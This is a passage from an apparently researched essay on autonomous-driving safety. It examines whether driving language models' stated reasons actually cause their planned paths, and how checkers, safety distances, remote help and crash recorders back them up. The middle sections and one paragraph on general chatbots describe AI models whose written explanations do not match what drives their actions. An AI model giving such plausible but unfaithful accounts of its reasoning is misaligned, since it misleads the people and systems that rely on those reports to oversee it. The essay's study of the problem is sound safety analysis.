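An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that produced the behavior. It can be faithful even if the text itself had no effect on the behavior. It can also be faithful but wrong about the road, for example if the model brakes because it falsely detects a person and gives that person as its reason.

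Researchers test faithfulness by changing one thing and observing what else changes. If the relations were pure, two interventions would be enough to tell them apart:

| Relation | Change "slow down" to "keep speed" in the text | Remove the person from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Path changes | Text changes, and the path follows |
| Common source | Path stays the same | Text and path both change |
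| Rationalization | Path stays the same | Text changes, path stays the same |

A real model may mix all three. Researchers can also delete the text, alter other inputs such as the car's speed, or measure the model's attention to each input while it produces the path.

### A model that drove well without images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models with different parts of the data missing. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan's recordings of real driving. It covers 61 types of scenario, and a third of the samples are hard, such as turns and encounters with several pedestrians.

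Each sample contains images from eight cameras and text giving the car's speed, its positions over the past three seconds and a navigation target. Song and colleagues call the information in this text "priors". The model has to write its reasoning, then the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning that the models learned from. It was given the path the human driver went on to take and told to explain the driving decision without revealing that it knew the future. The training texts are therefore plausible reconstructions of the driver's reasons. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and sent back only two, but such a review can't establish what the driver was responding to.

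The main experiments used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tests drew 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. An open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For a closed-loop score, the model controls a simulated car while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and these are the results for three-second plans:

| What the model had | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions |
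|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images, priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images, reasoning, priors without motion history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Images, reasoning, navigation target only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Images, reasoning, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |
| Images and priors, but no driving training | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |

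Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, and neither did removing the images as well. The text-only model could not detect a pedestrian or a red light, yet it matched the full model's open-loop score even in the hard scenarios (91.53 against 91.31). Removing the priors lowered the score by 38 points.

A likely explanation is that a car's path over three seconds can usually be predicted closely from its speed, recent path and destination. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores reflect a weakness in the benchmark. This also limits their conclusion, because if a model can score well by extrapolating, the test can't show whether it would use its reasoning when extrapolation fails. The rows also compare separately trained models, and one model may rely on its text even if another learns to do equally well without any.

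Swapping text avoids the second problem because it changes what a single trained model has written. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model go on to generate the path. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 open-loop and 92.17 closed-loop. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

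These scores can miss small changes in the plans, however. At three seconds, the open-loop test counts a planned path as a miss only if some point on it is more than 6 metres from the human's path. Slowing at 1 m/s² shortens the distance covered in three seconds by only 4.5 metres, so the swap could have produced mild braking in many scenes without lowering the score. The scores are good evidence that the plans did not reverse whenever the text did, but weaker evidence that the text had no effect.

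The attention measurements also don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. In the final layer of one model, 11.5% of the attention went to the images while the model wrote its reasoning. While it wrote the path, 1.8% went to the images, 27.0% to the priors and 19.4% to the reasoning. The share that went to the reasoning is not negligible, and attention doesn't show whether the information changed the result.

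### False motion data and a reversed history

Song and colleagues also devised a probe that needs no retraining. It adds a false sideways speed to the priors and measures how far the end of the planned path moves. At 10 m/s, a 10% perturbation adds a false sideways speed of 1 m/s, which would carry the car 3 metres off course in three seconds. The ratio in the table below compares the measured shift with the distance the false speed would carry the car.

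| False sideways speed, as a share of forward speed | Average shift of the endpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At 10%, the path moved more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car, even though the images showed the car's real surroundings. This shows that the model depends dangerously on the priors. But every planner has to use the car's own speed, so sensitivity to it doesn't prove that the model ignores its text.

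In another version of the probe, the researchers mirrored the car's recent path, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, but didn't change the images. The planned maneuver changed direction. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still correctly supported the original direction while the path went the other way, so the text can't have been the reason for the path in those cases.

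The model in these probes had already been trained with reinforcement learning. It produced several answers for each scene, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. This had not improved its planning, with scores of 92.25 and 91.74. Song and colleagues treat this as a stress test of the disconnect, but no part of the reward depended on whether the path followed the text. Accurate positions and speeds accounted for 90% of the reward, and using the required format accounted for the rest.

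Applying the same training directly to the original model raised its scores to 77.84 and 84.51. Without priors, the scores were 27.84 and 55.44, and the collision rate was 20.41%. The paper describes the results without priors as far worse than the original model's, which is true of the open-loop score and collisions but not of the closed-loop score.

The researchers then added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered. The model learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but this made almost no difference to how it planned. A 10% perturbation still moved its path by 5.77 metres.

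The conclusion covers three models the team trained: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and OmniDrive. OmniDrive learned detection and planning as separate tasks and didn't write reasoning before its path, so its results show reliance on priors but can't show whether a path follows written reasoning. The team also ran the probe on GPT-4o without training it on driving, and a 10% perturbation moved its path by 2.55 metres. Song and colleagues call the disconnect fundamental to current training methods, which is a stronger claim than evidence from fairly small models, one dataset and three-second plans can support.

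### Training a model to match its words

Nvidia's researchers argue that poor labels are part of the problem. Existing datasets contain vague advice such as "be cautious", background details such as sunny weather, and causes that appear only later in the video. Their Chain of Causation labels tie each reasoning text to decisions from a fixed list, such as yielding, following the car ahead or changing lanes, with at most one decision about speed and one about steering.

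A human annotator first watches the two seconds before the decision and lists what might influence it. The annotator watches the next six seconds only after making this list, then chooses the decision that the driver made and writes an explanation that uses the listed factors. GPT-5 produces most of the labels by a similar procedure. In an evaluation that also relied on GPT-5, the structured texts scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. These labels are made more carefully than DriveMind's, but they still describe why a human driver probably acted, and the model may later plan the same maneuver for a different reason.

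Models trained on the labels drove better than models trained only on paths. In challenging scenes, each model proposed six paths, and the average distance between the closest one and the human's path fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. Training on short descriptions of maneuvers, without causes, reduced it to 0.928 metres, about half of the full improvement. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference within the margin of error.

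The team used reinforcement learning with a consistency reward to make the text and the planned path agree. Software converts the path into simple actions, such as gentle deceleration or steering left, and extracts the intended behavior from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or the software can't interpret the text. A large reasoning model provides a separate reward by grading the text from 0 to 5 against the reference label.

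These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Average path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

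The second row shows the risk of judging an explanation by how good it sounds. Rewarding the text alone raised its grade by almost half, but the text then matched the car's own plan less often. Adding the consistency reward solved that problem and also made the paths more accurate.

### Why agreement is not causation

A model can earn the consistency reward by making its path follow its text, by learning to predict the path it is about to produce and describing that, or by basing both the path and the text on the same internal features. The score would be 0.85 in each case.

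Some agreement also arises simply because certain maneuvers are common. If 60% of planned paths kept to the lane at a steady speed (an invented figure), a model that always wrote "keep lane, keep speed" would score 0.6 without using its cameras.

The more serious gap is that the reward checks the action in the sentence but not the cause. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" get the same reward if the path slows. The reasoning grade covers the cause, but only by comparing the model's text with a label about a human driver. Neither reward tests which object in the scene changed the path.

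The driving gains also don't show whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Learning to explain decisions may teach the language model to represent pedestrians and traffic lights better, which would help the action expert even if it never used the finished sentence. Deleting or altering the sentence in the trained model would test whether the action expert uses it.

### Changing the sentence, then the street

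In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on four models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They kept the images fixed and changed each model's own text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler, negated the decision, had another language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or inserted a decision from another scene.

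Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

If negating "slow down" moves the path by 1.1 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.8 metres (invented figures), the change in meaning accounts for only 0.3 metres. Because this comparison measures changes in the path directly, it can detect mild braking that the nuPlan scores might miss.

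For all four models, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras. Some of that gap is expected, because blanking the cameras removes far more information than changing one sentence. Weak dependence on the text can also make the car safer. If someone changes the text to "the path is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. Even so, weak dependence rules out a strong causal chain from the text to the path.

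The first test doesn't rule out a common source, so the researchers also edited the camera images. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and discarded cases in which traces of the object remained. They conclude from both tests that the models' stated reasons are only weakly coupled to their driving.

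As in the roadworks example, testing an explanation by removing one object from the scene can mislead if the car had two reasons to act. A car that stops for both a pedestrian and a red light should stay stopped when the pedestrian is removed, even if its explanation was faithful.

According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only from labels, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning evidently didn't produce a strong link between the meaning of the text and the path.

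To shrink Alpamayo-1.5, Kim and colleagues estimated how much removing each internal unit would harm the reasoning text and how much it would harm the path. The two rankings of units largely agreed through layer 21 of the language model but diverged in the later layers. This fits quite well with the text and the path having a common source, where early layers process the scene for both and later layers specialize. But the evidence is indirect, because a unit can matter for both outputs without either one causing the other.

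Pruned models also suggest that much of a model's ability to answer questions about driving scenes can disappear before its driving suffers. With 24% of the parameters removed, models pruned by a method that protected both driving and question answering drove about as well as those pruned by the best alternatives, or slightly better, but kept far more of their ability to answer questions. At 30%, the reasoning collapsed under every other method, and driving also deteriorated much more than under the protective method. The planned path may depend on coherent text, or heavy pruning may damage the scene processing that both need.

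*CausalDriveBench*, by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), tests whether models understand which objects matter. Its 7,285 questions distinguish between objects that affect the car now (such as a green light at an intersection), objects that soon could (a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk), and objects that are merely visible (a parked car). The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing.

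The benchmark also requires driving models to plan a path for an altered scene, for example one with the traffic light changed to red. The models' accuracy on the questions was statistically uncorrelated with their accuracy on these paths. Many models overreacted to the change, and others produced nearly the same path as before. A comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate correlation, and a model may reason badly about hypothetical scenes yet report its actual reasons correctly. Still, a fluent answer about what matters in a scene does not guarantee that the model will plan accordingly.

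General language models have similar limits. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the activation pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Self-reports therefore have some connection to internal states, but in these experiments they were far too unreliable to serve as a record of them. Newer models may do better, and neither experiment involved driving.

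### What another subsystem can infer from the text

The text is most useful as a report about the scene. If it mentions a person on the left, other subsystems can check that against lidar and radar, as they would any camera detection. They should not treat it as independent of the car's other camera software. The person may not even exist, because Nvidia's researchers warn that a model trained only on labels may give causes that aren't in the scene.

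The planned path is better evidence of what the car will do than the model's stated explanation, because the controller will follow the path. A parallel braking system should check whether the path leaves room for a pedestrian, and it should be no less ready to brake because the explanation mentions them.

When a driving language model says "a person is crossing, so slow down", the least trustworthy part is the claim that the person is the reason for slowing. Unlike Gilpin's explanations, the sentence doesn't include a record of the premises the decision depended on. Another subsystem therefore can't assume that the car would speed up if the person turned out to be a shadow, or that it will slow for the next person.

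A contradiction between text and path is still worth detecting, and Nvidia's consistency rule could do this during a drive. At the 0.83 agreement in the table's last row, it would flag 17% of plans. A car that makes ten plans a second would have nearly two alarms a second, some only because the software couldn't interpret the text. The rate may be lower in ordinary traffic, since Nvidia chose test scenes that involve a decision.

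Such an alarm would not show whether the text or the path was wrong. When Song and colleagues reversed the car's history, the text was right but the path was wrong. Comparing them would have caught the error, but only because the path had not followed from the text. In a model with a perfect causal chain, a false sentence would produce a matching false path, and the comparison would find nothing. The more faithful the text is, the less useful it is for checking the plan, so the car still needs a check from a source that the model doesn't control.

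## What the vehicle does when its subsystems disagree

A car travelling at 45 mph that checks its subsystems ten times a second moves 2 metres between checks, so it has little time to respond when a check fails. It can respond, from mildest to most severe, by discounting one source, slowing down, letting a separate checker take control, requesting help from a remote assistant, or seeking a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that can no longer drive safely.

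### Discounting a source or slowing down

Discounting a source barely affects the car's motion, but the car has to identify which report is wrong. If it discounts the radar when the camera and lidar have both missed a pedestrian, it loses the only correct report. Discounting a source also leaves fewer modules for locating the next fault. It is often safer to discount only the doubtful part of a report. In Tempe, the car could have discounted the label it assigned to Herzberg but kept her position and past movement.

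A car can slow down before it has identified which report is wrong. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs 29 metres to stop from 20 m/s but only 16 metres from 15 m/s. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 44 metres, so gentle braking suits disagreements that arise early. Later disagreements require harder braking, and the car must then check what is behind it.

Needless braking can hurt people. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated sudden braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2025) reports that the cars contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. Zoox's chronology, filed with NHTSA, describes two crashes from April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating to overtake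 hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard as a motorcycle came up quickly from behind. Zoox updated the software and later filed a recall, although its preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect. Neither document identifies the subsystem that triggered the braking.

### Handing control to a simpler system

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, explains the switching rule using two regions. The safe region contains the states the designers accept and excludes collisions. The smaller recovery region contains the states from which the backup can always keep the vehicle in the safe region. The backup takes over when the vehicle reaches the edge of the recovery region.

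Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane ahead, the car is moving at 20 m/s, and the backup brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car travels 4 metres during the delay and about 29 more while braking. The main planner may therefore drive when the truck is 40 metres away, but the backup must take over at 33. At 25 metres the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it has left the recovery region because the backup can no longer stop it in time. By this standard, Uber's action suppression began only after the car had left the recovery region.

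Simplex works well in aircraft, where a suitable backup often exists. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that uses a predefined roll-and-pull maneuver to prevent collisions with the ground. A car has no equally dependable maneuver, because even braking can cause a crash.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers also have to design the switching rule separately for each use. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes one such rule. The software calculates everywhere the car could go over a short period, predicts where another vehicle will go by assuming it keeps its speed and direction, and switches to the backup if the two areas overlap. That assumption would have worked for Herzberg, who kept walking, but the software would have needed her velocity, which Uber's tracker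 repeatedly lost.

A cautious rule keeps the car safe but takes control away from the main planner more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several backups. They report that the design stayed safe when they injected faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by checking its behavior at runtime. Its case studies were coordinated robots and groups of F-16 aircraft. The safety guarantees in both papers depend on knowing the vehicle's surroundings correctly.

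Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the planner and its monitor a doer and a checker. Only the checker has to meet the strictest engineering requirements, provided that the doer cannot compromise safety. He suggests testing this by assuming that the doer is malicious and knows the whole design. A planner that can override the checker's veto fails this test. A planner also fails if its object list is the checker's only source, because if it left a pedestrian off the list, the checker would miss the pedestrian too.

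### Why the checker needs evidence

Giving the checker its own perception creates another difficulty. Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions), and argue that a conventional design can't be all three. For example, a simple monitor that brakes when 10% of lidar points come from nearby could miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer points. A more sensitive monitor would brake for snowflakes. Filtering out the snow would solve this, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

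An alternative is to require the main software to justify its proposed action by sending the monitor a certificate. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings that support it, and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The sensors sign their data cryptographically so that the main software can't alter it. To drive straight ahead, for instance, the software must supply lidar points from beyond the stopping distance, spread densely enough across the lane that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. The software can use any method to filter out snow, because the monitor only checks the points the software selects.

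This is close to the kind of explanation that Gilpin wanted from subsystems, with premises that another component can test. It also doesn't depend on how the system classifies an object. In Tempe, the ADS no longer had room to stop within its own limits once Herzberg began to enter the Volvo's lane, so from then on it could not have produced a valid certificate for that stopping distance, however it classified her. The evidence for the method is still limited, since Chow and colleagues tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. A faulty sensor could also sign wrong data.

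### A formula for the safe distance

The distance a car needs also depends on how hard the vehicle in front might brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that makes such assumptions explicit. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli driving-technology company. For two cars traveling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

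*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*𝒻²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s² (illustrative values). The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. If the gap falls below this, the rear car must brake at *b* or more once the response time has passed, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

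Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never rear-ends the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. If the front car brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies. Setting *B* to infinity would remove that risk but raise the safe distance in the example to 54 metres, as if the front car were standing still. They acknowledge that this would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to help choose the values.

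*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the longitudinal rules of RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds RSS into a layered Simplex design, in which a second backup takes over when the conditions for the first no longer hold. But neither proof can establish that perception supplied the right positions and speeds, and a car can't calculate its distance to a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

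### What companies say they run

Zoox describes its checker in more detail than most companies do. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) reproduces the company's safety case, which includes a collision check that has its own perception and algorithms. The check determines whether the main system's planned path is safe or it should intervene. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, adds that the check processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning.

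This design avoids the problem of a shared object list, but deep learning makes the checker harder to verify, and degraded raw sensor data could affect both systems. Zoox's summary doesn't give the rates of correct interventions, false alarms or misses. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methodology and is not an independent certification.

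Mobileye uses one perception channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own model of the surroundings, and Electronics360 reports that the company filters each one separately through RSS. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. This is good evidence that each channel can support driving, but it doesn't show that the channels fail independently.

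Mobileye claims that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. If each channel had a dangerous miss in one hour out of 32,000, independent misses would coincide in about one hour in a billion, which is the fatality target in the RSS paper. But if one in a thousand of each channel's misses came from a shared cause, the rate of coinciding misses would be about 33 times as high. The multiplication is also valid only if either channel alone can make the car brake. The car would then brake for either channel's false alarms, so it would brake needlessly almost twice as often as with one channel.

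NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz use a learned end-to-end system in the Mercedes CLA alongside a conventional one, which NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its launch announcement which stack prevails when they disagree. The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise it. The car earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, but that rating covers the whole car and doesn't measure how well one stack catches the other's mistakes. As with Waymo's onboard check of every trajectory, the claim that the second layer makes the car safer is supported only by the company's own statements.

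### How long to wait before acting

Any of these checkers will sometimes raise a false alarm. If a checker runs ten times a second and wrongly reports a failure in 1% of its checks, it produces 360 false alarms an hour. The vehicle can reduce this number by acting only after three failures in a row. If the errors are independent, the rate falls to about 36,000 checks an hour × 0.01³, or 0.036 false alarms an hour, which is one every 28 hours. This adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 45 mph travels about 4 metres.

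But errors in successive frames aren't independent. The car moves only 2 metres between frames, so the plume of steam or the reflection that caused the first error looks nearly the same in the next frame. Suppose the checker is still wrong 1% of the time, but each false result has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false results an hour then come in about 36 runs averaging ten frames each. In the table below, each run counts as one alarm if it is long enough to trigger one. The 90% is invented, but it shows how much the number of alarms depends on whether errors are independent.

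| Failures required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, persistent errors | Extra distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 4 m |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 24 | 8 m |
| 10 | Almost none | 14 | 18 m |

When errors persist, the three-failure filter removes only a fifth of the false alarms. Waiting nearly a second, about as long as Uber's action suppression, still leaves 14 false alarms an hour. Adding a second moment in time helped more in Antonante and colleagues' Apollo experiments, but their method did more than count repeated failures.

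The filter also delays correct alarms by more than 0.2 seconds when a hazard is hard to detect. If the checker has a 50% chance of detecting a dark figure in each frame, it needs 14 frames on average to get three detections in a row, even if its misses are independent. The alarm then comes 1.3 seconds after the first frame, by which time the car has traveled 26 metres.

The car can make better use of the waiting time by checking a different type of sensor, which steam or a reflection may not affect. It can also respond in stages, releasing the throttle and preparing the brakes at the first failure, then braking hard only if the evidence holds up. A false alarm then causes little disruption, and the car loses less distance if the alarm is real.

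### Asking a person

Remote assistance is slower. A Waymo car sends a request in an ambiguous situation and can reject the answer, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Zoox's remote staff also offer guidance, such as an alternate route, but don't drive the car. techyes (2026) reports that Waymo puts the network delay at about 150 milliseconds for US centers and 250 for those abroad. The person still needs time to understand the scene, and a car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so remote assistance suits only a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

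When the car asks a remote person for help, it has to send enough information for them to judge the scene. That person can still be wrong, as in the case of a Waymo car and a school bus. The car can reject the advice, but this offers limited protection because it asked for help when its own software couldn't settle the question.

Remote help can also suffer a common-cause failure, when one event such as a blackout makes many cars uncertain at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software treats these as four-way stops but sometimes requests remote confirmation. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in requests created a backlog and that delayed responses contributed to congestion.

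Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty to help a fleet of 3,000 cars. If 300 cars sent a request at once and each answer took 30 seconds (invented figures), the last cars would wait two and a half minutes. It is hard to judge how often cars depend on this help. According to techyes, seven companies declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene when Senator Ed Markey asked them.

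### Stopping can be dangerous too

If the car can't resolve the problem, it can try to reach a minimal risk condition. To do this, it needs to know where it can safely stop, whether its remaining sensors and brakes can get it there, and who is nearby. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues verified the logic that switches a car from its normal planners to a safe-stop planner. The proof covers the decision to switch, but the car still relies on perception to find a suitable place to stop.

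In June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that heavy smoke obscured and the crew had not yet marked off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. If it had only stopped when the doubt arose, it would have stayed in the way. Nobody was hurt, but the filing warns that driving near an active emergency scene in poor visibility can cause a crash or impede first responders.

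Pulling over can be worse than stopping, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Moving off after a stop carries a similar risk. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a Zoox defect in which a stopped or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive on. Zoox had a parallel system to detect impacts and alert its remote team, but it would not cover someone who lay down beside the car without being hit.

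A stop that is safe for one car may still be a poor choice for the whole fleet, because stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco blackout, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first.

### What the standards require of monitors

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, deals with hardware failures and software bugs. Developers identify hazards, rate how critical each one is, and set requirements to match. A monitor used to control a hazard must meet the requirements for that hazard's rating, and must detect and respond to a fault before it can cause harm. Zoox says it follows this process and uses fault trees to assess how well its monitors cover single faults. But a car with no faults can still make a dangerous decision, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out,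 and in Tempe the ADS reported no failure.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component failing, for example because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the conditions. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behavior and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a monitor that can brake, this includes the risk to a pedestrian it fails to detect and to a motorcyclist following the car when it brakes unnecessarily.

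UL 4600 requires a safety case, which Koopman (2024) defines as a structured argument supported by evidence, but it doesn't prescribe a particular monitor. If a company's argument depends on two channels failing independently, the company has to justify that claim. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and their behavior after release, so it also applies to a checker that uses deep learning. None of the four sets a maximum number of false alarms per hour for a driving monitor, so each company has to choose and defend its own limit.

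## Recording and testing subsystem accounts after a crash

After a crash, investigators can test a subsystem's account only against recorded data. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's recorders saved the car's motion, but only Uber's logs contained the object labels and predicted paths. Carmakers still divide the evidence in much the same way. Regulations standardize a few basic values, but developers keep most of the data that would explain a decision.

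### What the car records, and who holds it

An event data recorder (EDR) is a small memory, usually in the airbag controller, that saves data on the car's motion around the time of a collision. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automation was on and when it signaled the driver to take over. Developers also keep their own logs, which can include everything the subsystems sent one another.

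| Record | Content | Time covered | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR under US rules | Speed, throttle, brake on or off, seat belts, change of speed in the impact | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 | The car's owner |
| DSSAD under UN Regulation 157 | Times of switching on and off, takeover requests, emergency maneuvers, detected collisions | 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | National law decides who may read it |
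| Developer's logs | Can include sensor data, object lists, labels, predicted paths and plans | Mostly the developer's choice | The developer |

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets out what an event data recorder must save if a light vehicle has one, but doesn't require carmakers to fit one. None of the required values describes anything outside the car. The older requirement is two samples a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres between samples. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to ten samples a second over 20 seconds and set September 2027 as the first compliance date.

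A crash with a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder. Unless an airbag or similar device fires, Part 563 requires a recording only when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 39 mph slows by only about 2 km/h.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged within the preceding 30 seconds, and to report the most serious ones within five days. But the report is the company's own description, and NHTSA has to ask separately for the logs. California goes further by requiring autonomous vehicles to save, in a read-only format, sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which the manufacturer must keep for three years.

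UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system (DSSAD) that can show whether the car or the driver was in control, but not what the car had detected. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in June 2026, also calls for manufacturers to provide a safety case and report on vehicles in service. China's standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to providing the data needed for cross-checking because it covers the driving environment and the operation of the automated system as well as the car's motion.

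Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously save a robot's or vehicle's sensor data and relevant internal states. IEEE 7001, a standard from 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including accident investigators and expert witnesses. It doesn't oblige anyone to reach a particular level, but a regulator could use it to specify how much information a recorder must provide.

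In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) argue that logs should be sound (everything in them happened), complete (nothing that belongs in them is missing) and tamper-proof. They give the example of a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which somebody later finds broken. The robot's log shows when its bumper touched something. Wall contacts usually come about 30 seconds apart, or 5 seconds when the robot is turning, so a contact after 15 seconds suggests it hit the vase. But it may have hit a cat, which then knocked the vase over. Recording the robot's position every five seconds might have settled the question.

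Saving storage space is a poor reason not to record the messages between a car's modules. In the simulated drives in *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which used two open-source driving systems, 30 seconds of execution records took about 30 megabytes, or 3.6 gigabytes an hour. Raw camera and lidar data take far more space, so developers have a better reason to keep them only from around unusual events.

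### Testing the accounts in order

The order of the tests matters because a mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones.

1. Preserve the data and the exact software, including its settings, maps, sensor calibration and network weights. Uber changed its tracking and braking rules after the crash, so a replay on the later version would have tested a different system.
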